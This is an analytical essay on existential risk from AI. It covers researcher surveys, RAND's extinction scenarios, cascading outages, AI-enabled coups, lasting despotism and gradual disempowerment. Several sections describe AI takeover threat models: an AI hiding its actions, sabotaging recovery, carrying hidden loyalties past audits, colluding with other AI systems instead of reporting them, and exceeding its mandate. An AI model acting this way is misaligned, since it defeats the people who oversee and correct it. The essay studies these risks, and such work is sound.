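AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published the fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, although the answers date from December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

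In its main question, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. The main question had no deadline. It also combined extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher could answer 10% while thinking that extinction itself is very unlikely.

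*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 round. The median has since doubled to 10%, but the mean has barely moved. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its mind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the full account of the 2023 round, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents already gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

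The wording of a question can change the answers far more than that. In the latest survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same odds for 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled view. Their views on extinction are probably not much firmer.

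About 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey replied, and they may not be representative. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI risk hadn't opened the survey. The bias could also run the other way. Portfolio notes that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it drew from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may draw too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

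Selection can have a large effect on the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a slightly altered version of the question to the audience at a Harvard event on extinction. The audience was not a random sample, and its median answer before the event began was about 50%.

Estimates in the news have the same problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026) describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with twelve current and former staff of the big AI laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at roughly a half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and says they are not representative. Paul Christiano, a prominent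 alignment researcher, gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). These people know the newest systems well, so their alarm is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't show what their colleagues think.

A researcher can give a high estimate of the risk without supporting any particular policy. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one and 34% a slower one. Respondents also worried more about other harms. For example, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

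*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median answer of 10% to the question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, twice the researchers' figure. The models were probably trained on text about the earlier polls, so this result adds very little evidence.

### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study run in three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. They considered 24 kinds of AI risk and spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years.

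On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if organisations carry on as they are. They rated AI with dangerous capabilities highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21% and the centralisation of power at 18%. If governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimates fall to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from about 17% to 9% for misalignment, but none falls below 5%.

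These numbers use a broad definition of catastrophe, which makes them look much more frightening than AI Impacts'. An event counts if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or grave damage to things like democracy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, but it was not an existential catastrophe. The 24 figures also can't be added together, because one disaster could count under several headings.

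The experts also rated only the risks they specialised in, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. Specialists may take their own subject more seriously than outsiders do, and some of the experts had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all this, and add that they chose people for their knowledge of AI risks rather than their record of accurate forecasting.

### Experts and superforecasters

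The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on questions that resolve within a year or two. The participants exchanged arguments for months and could win money. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

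A later project at the institute had a group of sceptics and a group of people worried about AI spend weeks examining each other's reasons. At the end, the worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20% and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%, so ignorance of the other side's arguments can't explain the gap.

The superforecasters have a track record, but only on questions about the near future with plenty of precedents, and nobody has a track record on extinction. Specialists may have gone into the field because they were already worried, which would push their estimates up. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened before, which works badly for something that has never happened. The specialists did better on one AI question that has since been settled, though neither group did well. In 2022, the median superforecaster expected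 an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

### Putting numbers on events nobody has seen

Insurers can price fire risk because there have been many fires. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that advanced AI has no comparable history of accidents, and that analysts can't yet list what might go wrong, which they would need to do before estimating how likely it is. People also tend to assume that future disasters will resemble the worst they have already seen.

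In a standard insurance model, catastrophes arrive at random at some average rate, each causes a loss of random size, and the total loss is the sum. To use invented numbers, an accident that happens once in fifty years on average and costs $200 billion each time has an expected cost of $4 billion a year. Nobody can estimate the rate or the loss for an accident that no one has thought of, so it is counted as zero.

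Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of underwriters estimate each one's likelihood and cost, with both teams repeating the process many times. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a federal exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, given the wind speed and the amount of explosive. The method can reduce fear as well as raise it, because underwriters may find a vague fear implausible once it is written out in detail. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the method can't remove the deeper uncertainty.

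By this standard, a poll question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is vague. Each respondent imagines a different event, or no event in particular, and the median combines their answers. Such polls are good evidence that a large share of AI researchers don't dismiss the danger, but a government can't use them to determine whether the chance is 0.4% or 10%, and averaging the two doesn't help.

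Scenarios would probably be most useful for disasters that leave survivors and records, such as an AI agent disabling a payment network for a week. Underwriters can help less with extinction. They can judge whether the early steps of a scenario are plausible, but they have no loss data for the final step, and insurers have no commercial reason to price an event that would leave nobody to make a claim.

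## Could control of digital systems end in extinction or permanent collapse?

A hostile system that took over computer networks could do terrible damage without ending humanity. To cause an existential catastrophe, the damage would have to spread across the world, outlast people's attempts to stop it, and leave them unable ever to recover. There is plenty of evidence that failures spread through connected systems. Nobody has seen a civilisation-wide failure that people could not recover from, so the case for permanent collapse depends on reasoning about what survivors could do.

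### From a hazardous action to a permanent loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never regain the organisation, technology and industry that a civilisation needs. It treats permanent disempowerment separately because that can happen without any disaster. A catastrophe could kill billions of people without causing any of these three outcomes, and a collapse that lasts for centuries is not irreversible if people eventually rebuild.

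For sudden disasters they describe a chain, which goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system, or somebody using one, takes a hazardous action.
2. The action has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread.
4. People try to stop them and fail.
5. The damage grows into a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole.
6. People fail to preserve or rebuild enough, and the loss becomes permanent.

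Real events may skip stages or run several together. But evidence for one stage isn't evidence for the next, because each depends on different facts and calls for different expertise. Suppose an AI agent gets into the office computers of an electricity company. It may still be unable to cut the power if the company runs its switches on separate equipment. If it does black out a city, the effect on neighbouring regions depends on how their grids connect. Whether engineers can stop the blackout depends on staff, spare parts and practice. Even a national blackout would leave other countries with power, and survival after a worldwide one would depend on whether people could find enough food while they repaired the grid.

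The fourth link also depends on people working out what is happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials who had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to establish who or what was behind the attack.

Sienicki and Sienicki account for recovery separately when calculating existential risk. They multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that people then fail to avoid a permanent loss. For example, using invented numbers, if a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and people have a 95% chance of avoiding permanent loss afterward, the existential risk from that catastrophe is 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. The total risk also includes permanent losses that happen without a catastrophe.

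The chance of recovering from a catastrophe can be misleading on its own. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe and 10 of those end in permanent loss, so people recover from 90% of catastrophes. Better safeguards then prevent 80 of the recoverable catastrophes and 5 of the permanent ones. People recover from 10 of the remaining 15, or 67%. The chance of recovery has fallen even though the risk of permanent loss has halved, from 1% to 0.5%.

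### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on preventing nuclear catastrophe, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, and left aside whether it would try.

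They looked at three dangers: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate climate change. Nuclear war did not meet the standard. They thought that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild the population.

The team found pathogens harder to dismiss and considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. Vermeer pointed out, however, that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Leaving fewer than 5,000 would mean killing all but about one person in 1.6 million. The AI's main obstacle would be reaching communities that isolated themselves. Vermeer's article presents the danger with more confidence than the report does. According to the report, the team could not determine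 whether extinction was likely but "cannot rule out the possibility" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

The team concluded that ordinary global warming, even if an AI accelerated it, would leave people somewhere to live. Industrial gases with a much stronger warming effect than carbon dioxide could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of its hypothesis, but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. Somebody would have to hide manufacturing on an enormous scale from international monitoring.

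According to Vermeer, an AI would need all four of the following to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

An AI that killed most of the people who run power stations and data centres would probably cause its own shutdown before it reached the remaining survivors. To avoid this, it would first need robots that could do those people's work and repair each other. An AI that could only wreck the economy therefore poses a different danger from one that could also replace it.

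Vermeer stressed that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The first requirement is still less reassuring than it sounds, because a system could meet it by adopting extinction as a means to another goal.

Under RAND's method, anyone who predicts extinction must explain how the last few thousand people would die, which many takeover stories leave vague. But the study examined only three known dangers, mostly one at a time. RAND accepts that a capable opponent might combine methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, whatever its cause. A superintelligence might also find a method that RAND's three researchers didn't think of. That possibility is a fair reason not to treat the study as proof of safety, but it isn't evidence of danger.

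The study's finding on nuclear war also applies only to extinction. A war that left a few million survivors would not count as extinction under RAND's test, but it would still be the worst event in history. Whether it would cause a permanent collapse is a separate question. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, and European civilisation recovered. Survivors of a modern catastrophe would inherit books, tools and scrap metal, but they would have less accessible coal and oil than their ancestors did. This might slow rebuilding by centuries. A case that it would prevent rebuilding forever would have to explain why no later generation could find another way to rebuild.

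### What happened when real systems failed

Past failures of connected systems give some idea of how far along the chain events usually get. The figures are approximate.

| Failure | Size | Duration and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Ukrainian electricity companies, December 2015 | 225,000 customers without power | One to six hours; engineers restored supply by hand, but the companies' control systems took months to repair |
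| Attack on a substation near Kyiv, December 2016 | A fifth of the city's electricity demand | About an hour; engineers again restored supply by hand |
| NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine, June 2017 | $10 billion of damage worldwide | Days to months; companies rebuilt their networks |
| Faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers | CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes; most machines were back within about a week |
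| Microsoft 365 outage, November 2026 | 420 million people; $7 billion of losses | Almost 24 hours; engineers repaired and restarted servers in groups |

The Microsoft figures come from the advisory firm Anderson Economic Group. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) compares them with the firm's estimate for the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, which affected about 50 million people and cost nearly $10.7 billion at today's prices. That is roughly $214 per person, compared with $17 for the Microsoft outage. The number of people a failure affects is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms each of them. A power cut stops lifts, trains and water pumps, while losing email for a day is only a nuisance for most people.

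Some of the harm from the Microsoft outage was more serious. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that hospitals in Britain cancelled some operations and staff went back to paper records. Courts and government offices in several countries also had trouble. But Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), and it ruled out both a cyberattack and AI as the cause.

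Longer outages are deadlier. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, it took about eleven months to restore electricity to the last homes. A study commissioned by the island's government estimated nearly 3,000 excess deaths from the storm and its aftermath in the first five months or so. The island had help from the mainland, and many residents could leave. After a worldwide failure, there would be no unaffected region to send help or take people in.

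We can learn quite a lot from these cases about spread and repair, but not much about the worst that could happen. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker that recorded 62 major outages at four cloud companies from January 2020 to 10 November 2026. None of them ended civilisation, but that record alone can't rule out a nearly 5% chance of disaster in each outage. The main reason to think the chance is far lower is that people understand how such outages work and how to repair them. Any such record is also biased, because only a species that has survived everything so far can compile one. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of academic work on the subject, notes that some cataclysms in Earth's past might have wiped people out if they had happened now.

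### When safeguards fail together

Suppose a hazardous action has already happened, and each of the five links that follow it has a 50% chance of occurring. If the links are independent, the chance that all five occur is 0.5^5, or about 3%. Carlsmith's product does not require this assumption.

Now suppose that all five links depend on one common cause, such as whether power companies, hospitals, emergency services and food distributors all rely on the same vulnerable software. Suppose also that there is an even chance that they do, and that each link has a 90% chance of occurring if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. Each link's overall chance is still 50%. But the chance that all five occur is 59% in the first case and almost zero in the second, which averages out at about 30%. This is more than nine times as high as it would be if the links were independent. With a weaker common cause,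 which moves each link only to 70% or 30%, the total is about 8.5%.

Dependence between the links can also reduce the risk. An early disaster might frighten governments into disconnecting equipment and sending help. If the first two links each keep their 50% chance, but the other three each drop to 20% once those two have happened, the chance of all five happening falls to 0.2%.

The Microsoft outage is a real example of safeguards failing together. The company runs two separate gateway systems so that its services can switch between them when something goes wrong, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). About 15 hours before the outage, Teams, its meeting service, made a routine switch to the gateway that also handled email. This added traffic to servers with a hidden defect while nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was offline for another reason. As servers failed, the system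 sent their traffic to the others, which then failed too. Within two hours more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, and a separate fault let the problem spread past the barriers between parts of the network.

Microsoft had several layers of protection, but some of them passed the overload along. Multiplying the layers' failure rates would therefore have greatly underestimated the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that safeguards against AI may likewise fail all at once if they share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption, so adding more such safeguards may not help.

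### An opponent who works against recovery

A capable AI that wanted a disaster to last would try to prevent repairs, which an accident can't do. The engineers in Ukraine could work the switches by hand, and Microsoft's engineers could write a repair without anything trying to stop them. The shipping company Maersk, one of NotPetya's victims, was luckier. It rebuilt its network from a server in Ghana that had escaped only because a power cut had taken it offline, as the journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired. An AI trying to prevent recovery would look for spare servers like that one and disable them.

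Human attackers have already tried to prevent recovery. In 2015 the attackers in Ukraine also wiped computers and flooded a company's phone lines, so that customers had trouble reporting the blackout. The security firm Dragos later concluded that the attackers in 2016 had hoped the engineers' own repairs would cause lasting physical damage. That part of the attack failed. These cases show that recovery from an attack can be harder than recovery from accidents would suggest, but also that attackers who plan to prevent recovery may fail.

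A superintelligence might manage it better, but it would still face RAND's fourth requirement. The electricity and spare parts that people need to recover are largely the ones that keep its own computers running. It could avoid this problem by taking control first and keeping the economy going. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that "there's no hurry" once people have lost control, because the system could take as long as it liked to kill them and could order some people to act against others. This strongly answers the claim that scattered survivors would always hold out, since the system could spend centuries searching for them. But it assumes that the system already has permanent control, which would itself be an existential catastrophe even if everyone was still alive.

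## How could it make lasting despotism possible?

A superintelligent system, or people who command one, could hold permanent control over humanity. In the first case, the system would pursue aims that nobody could change any longer. In the second, a president, a general or the head of an AI company would give the orders and the system would carry them out.

A coup by people using AI can turn into a takeover by the AI itself. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about people who use AI to seize power. A commenter on the LessWrong version pointed out that such people would have to trust their AI systems during the coup and couldn't easily use other people to control those systems, so a misaligned system could very easily take power for itself.

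### Why rulers need other people

Every ruler has needed other people to guard the palace, collect taxes and arrest opponents, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners in Moscow tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Refusing an order doesn't always stop it from being carried out. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. The Chinese authorities put him in prison, and his army went in under other officers.

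The general public is probably a weaker check than the army. The economist Ludwig von Mises thought that dictators must follow public opinion or be overthrown, but Caplan (2007), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, argued that he seriously overestimated the power of revolution to discipline them. A dictator may therefore need the loyalty of only a small part of the population, but no dictator has yet ruled without any loyal supporters.

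Dictators also need people to watch other people. Hanson (2021) argues in *Will tech help totalitarians?* that governments fall when enough people who could fight them coordinate a rebellion. A totalitarian government therefore tries to stop people from discussing rebellion. It controls schools and news media, and hides spies among the population and its own officials.

AI would make spying on a whole population much cheaper. In its last years East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or roughly one for every sixty people. If a person speaks 16,000 words a day, a language model would have to process about 8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to read a year of their conversation. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, that would cost about 80 cents per person, or roughly $13 million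 a year for the whole of East Germany. This excludes the cost of recording the conversations, but messages, payments and phone locations already leave digital records.

An inexpensive surveillance system can still make many mistakes. Suppose that 1,600 of those 16 million people are plotting against the government, and that the system correctly flags 99% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would then flag about 160,000 innocent people, a hundred for every plotter. Human police would struggle to investigate them all. These errors would matter less to a government that had also automated enforcement and didn't mind punishing innocent people. It could freeze the bank accounts and cancel the travel passes of everyone flagged, and no official would be in a position to object.

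### How a few people could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI could let a very small group, or even one person, stage a coup in an established democracy. They describe three ways AI could make this easier and suggest safeguards against each.

The most direct way is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to the leader. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure, but eventually the leader would no longer need to recruit conspirators. The proposed safeguard is to have the systems obey the law rather than an individual, and refuse to help with a coup no matter who asks. Governments would also set rules for their own use of AI and buy the systems they most depend on from several independent suppliers.

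Another danger is hidden loyalty. The leaders of an AI company could build a system that passes every security test but secretly serves them, and then sell it to the army. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they might build the same loyalty into them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want experts to audit systems for hidden loyalties, and developers to secure the training process so that a few insiders can't tamper with it.

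There is some evidence that audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could only talk to the model and could not examine its internal workings or training data. Auditors therefore seem to need much more access than an ordinary customer has, and a superintelligent system might hide its loyalties far better than this model did.

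The remaining danger is exclusive access to the best system. Suppose one developer's system is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons research and breaking into computers. A few senior people at the company or in government could use it in private to gain power, while any opponents had only weaker systems. The proposed remedy is to give several independent groups access to the best systems, increase government oversight of the companies that build them, and avoid concentrating development in a single project. Wider access conflicts with another aim of safety policy, which is to limit how many people could misuse a system that can design weapons.

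All of these safeguards need to be in place before a coup, because a leader who already controls the army's AI systems can cancel the audits. Replacing an army would also require many machines that work without human crews and mechanics, but a coup needs fewer, since a small force can be enough if everybody else stays at home.

### Why such a regime might last

*Stable totalitarianism* observes that war, resistance and failed succession have typically brought down totalitarian states. A regime that took power would have to deal with all three to last.

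A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has a 13% chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 600 million of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 0.07% and keep it there, which would require much more than an unusually efficient secret police.

Bryan Caplan considered whether despotism could last in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). According to the extracts in Econlib (2005), he asked whether the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China became freer under Deng Xiaoping after Mao's death. Caplan concluded that a totalitarian regime's survival depends mainly on succession. Totalitarian states that coexist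 with freer ones have to expose potential successors to outside influences or fall dangerously behind their rivals, but this exposure may cause the successors to lose faith in the system.

A despotism can last for generations even without AI. One family has ruled North Korea since the 1940s, through two successions and with a rich democracy next door, although the country has fallen far behind that neighbour.

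Caplan thought the great technological danger was anything that helps solve the succession problem. His guess, quoted in Econlib (2008), was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more.

AI could make despotism last by making succession unnecessary. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue it for millions of years. People forget, reinterpret their founders' wishes and die, whereas an AI system can store many exact copies of its goals and compare them. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong on a given point, and the errors are independent, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and among five about 0.001%.

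Exact copying preserves the words of an instruction but not their meaning. An instruction to protect the nation's honour could mean almost anything after a thousand years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that the regime could also preserve minds that understood the original intention and consult them when a new question arose. The systems could then keep enforcing the ruler's orders long after his death.

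This would make lock-in possible but not inevitable. A ruler might prefer to remain free to change his mind, and the initial instructions might contain a mistake that brings the regime down. Foreign enemies, if any remained, could also destroy it.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes a world without outside enemies. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control major matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom didn't think singletons were bad in themselves, since they could prevent arms races and wars. (Critics worry that a world authority created to enforce limits on AI could itself become a bad one.)

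If one country turns bad, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people that life could be better. A bad singleton has no neighbours to do any of this. Bostrom thought a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could prevent challenges from within. But he also said widespread encryption might make some centralised singletons harder to form.

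### The slow route

People could also lose control without a coup or a despot. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and economies serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. AI that does the work better and more cheaply would remove this dependence, and Kulveit and colleagues think people's steering would then weaken too.

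A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to a "rentier state", which gets its money from something like oil and can ignore its citizens. Automating the police and army would remove the possibility that they refuse orders. If AI drafted and interpreted laws, they might become too complicated for people to use.

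Nobody has to intend this result. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officers in charge may fear losing to an enemy that acts faster. The effects also reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on persuading governments and the public to let them replace more.

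Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, with less crime and better public services, but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI systems outbid them. The relative kind would be harder to resist, since it would be hard to organise a revolution while people were living well.

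The comparison with oil states has exceptions. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Governments also court pensioners, who do little paid work, because they vote. These cases suggest that political rights can survive without economic usefulness, at least if people already have those rights. But they are limited evidence, because pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and Norway still needs its people to run the country.

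Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat society as passive. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse, not the feedback that would slow them down. People form movements, parties and unions, and they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Bank customers who expect a failure can cause it by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take their jobs may likewise fight it years before it can. "Social singularity" is Jedlička's term for a social upheaval caused by people expecting such a threshold to approach.

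He is right that a slide with no serious opposition is unlikely. But Kulveit and colleagues do address why people wouldn't notice and coordinate to stop it, arguing that the pressures on the economy, politics and culture undermine attempts to use any one of them to protect another. Opposition also needs leverage, and a strike does much less harm to an employer who was about to replace the workers than to one who needs them. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while people still have something to withhold. A violent conflict over AI might also help a would-be despot, who could promise to restore order.

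### Could people judge a superintelligent government?

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that even if a superintelligent government ruled well, we would have no adequate account of how its authority could be legitimate. Because all rulers have been human, theories of government have taken for granted that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, so that citizens can follow the reasons for a decision, judge the results and contest them.

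To test the idea, Rost considers a fairly mild case. A single superintelligent system has authority over one limited matter, such as checking compliance with a treaty. It at least tries to do its job, people can legally override it, and its mandate needs regular renewal. Rost applies six tests:

| Test | Result for the superintelligent system |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Fails if people can't follow its reasons; needs new political theory |
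| Accountability | Depends on technical progress |
| Correction and shutdown | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
| Freedom from domination | Fails because it could interfere at will; needs new political theory |
| Limits on its scope | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Fails because everything relies on one system; several systems might help |

A central bank is subject to several checks. Even if it explains its reasoning badly, legislators can question its governor, their economists can check whether prices are stable, and politicians can appoint somebody else. One of these checks can be weak without weakening the others. With a superintelligent system, people might be unable to understand its explanations, judge its performance or tell whether a sanction had worked. The checks would then fail together, because they all depend on people being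 able to evaluate the system.

The limits on the superintelligence's scope would probably weaken as it succeeded. Legislatures would give it more tasks because it had done earlier ones well. In an emergency it might exceed its mandate, and people might approve afterwards because it had saved them.

People may be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasoning only because they lack the tools to inspect it, which researchers may yet invent. But if the reasoning is beyond human minds even when fully laid out, no tool will be enough. Rost expects the second case but accepts that the first would substantially change the assessment. People can also judge some things by results. For example, a patient who knows no surgery can still find out how many of a surgeon's patients survived. Rost replies that a superintelligent system could influence the measures people use to judge it.

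Rost also considers the objection that the argument is circular. The tests come from democratic theory, which requires citizens to understand their government, so a ruler defined as beyond human understanding seems bound to fail them. Rost answers that the tests give varied results for existing institutions, including courts and central banks, but this is not a full answer because humans run all of them. In a better reply, Rost accepts that the tests contain this assumption and says that exposing it is part of the point. The argument then shows that existing theory can't justify such a government, not that the government would treat people badly.

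People sometimes accept authority they can't judge. A small child can't evaluate her guardian, but other adults can, and a court can remove the guardian. Under a superintelligent government, the closest equivalent to those adults would be another system of similar ability.

### Rivals, competing systems and machines that refuse

The existence of other countries is the best reason to doubt that a coup would lead to permanent world despotism. A dictator who used AI to take over one country would still need a decisive strategic advantage to defeat the rest. Without one, the result might be a long-lived dictatorship in a single country, which would be terrible for its people but not an existential catastrophe.

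Rival powers offer less protection if they are dictatorships too. AI could also weaken Caplan's argument about successors, because a regime could use AI systems to learn from abroad without exposing its future leaders to foreign ideas. And rivalry makes the slow route more likely, since Kulveit and colleagues give fear of falling behind as one reason for states to hand decisions to AI. Having many competing powers lowers the risk of a single despot, but it also makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

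Competing AI systems within a country could also help. Rost suggests that several systems with different objectives could check each other, which is also part of the reason to buy from several suppliers. This works only if the systems are independent. Systems trained on similar data may share weaknesses, and they might gain more by cooperating than by reporting each other to people. If people can't understand one superintelligent system, they may not be able to tell whether several are colluding.

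The most direct way to replace the check that soldiers provide by refusing orders is to train AI models to refuse them too. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models under which they should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. If such training works reliably, it could be a stronger check than human conscience, because a general can replace an officer who refuses an order, but every copy of a model would refuse it.

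Uniformity is also a weakness, because whoever can retrain the model can remove its refusal to obey illegitimate orders from every copy at once, whereas no dictator has been able to change the minds of a whole army overnight. An illegitimate order may also look legal. The German parliament voted for the Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without it, after the Nazis had arrested or driven out many of its opponents. A model that knew only what its commanders told it might not recognise such a vote as part of a seizure of power. If it relied on its own judgement instead, and could not be overruled, people would have to trust it to judge which government was legitimate.

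## Is intelligence enough, or do time, knowledge and permissions set the limit?

In most takeover stories, intelligence alone is enough to obtain every other resource. Critics of this assumption can accept that superintelligence is possible, and even that it would be hostile, and still dispute how quickly it could take over.

### Control, then knowledge, then intelligence

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, makes this argument in the most detail. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) distinguishes three things that takeover stories tend to conflate. Intelligence is skill at picking ideas that turn out to be right when tested, given the same knowledge and computing budget as everyone else. Knowledge is what a system can look up without running experiments or getting past a permission barrier.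 Control is access in a broad sense, including physical reach and official authority.

Luuk scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1 and writes a system's impact as IKC + KC + C. The first term represents discovery, which needs all three. The second represents following a known recipe, which needs no great intelligence. The third represents the harm anyone can do through control alone, like a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits a police state. A system that scores 0.5 for intelligence, 0.5 for knowledge and 0.1 for control has an impact of 0.175. Raising its intelligence to the maximum increases its impact only to 0.2, while doubling its control increases it to 0.35.

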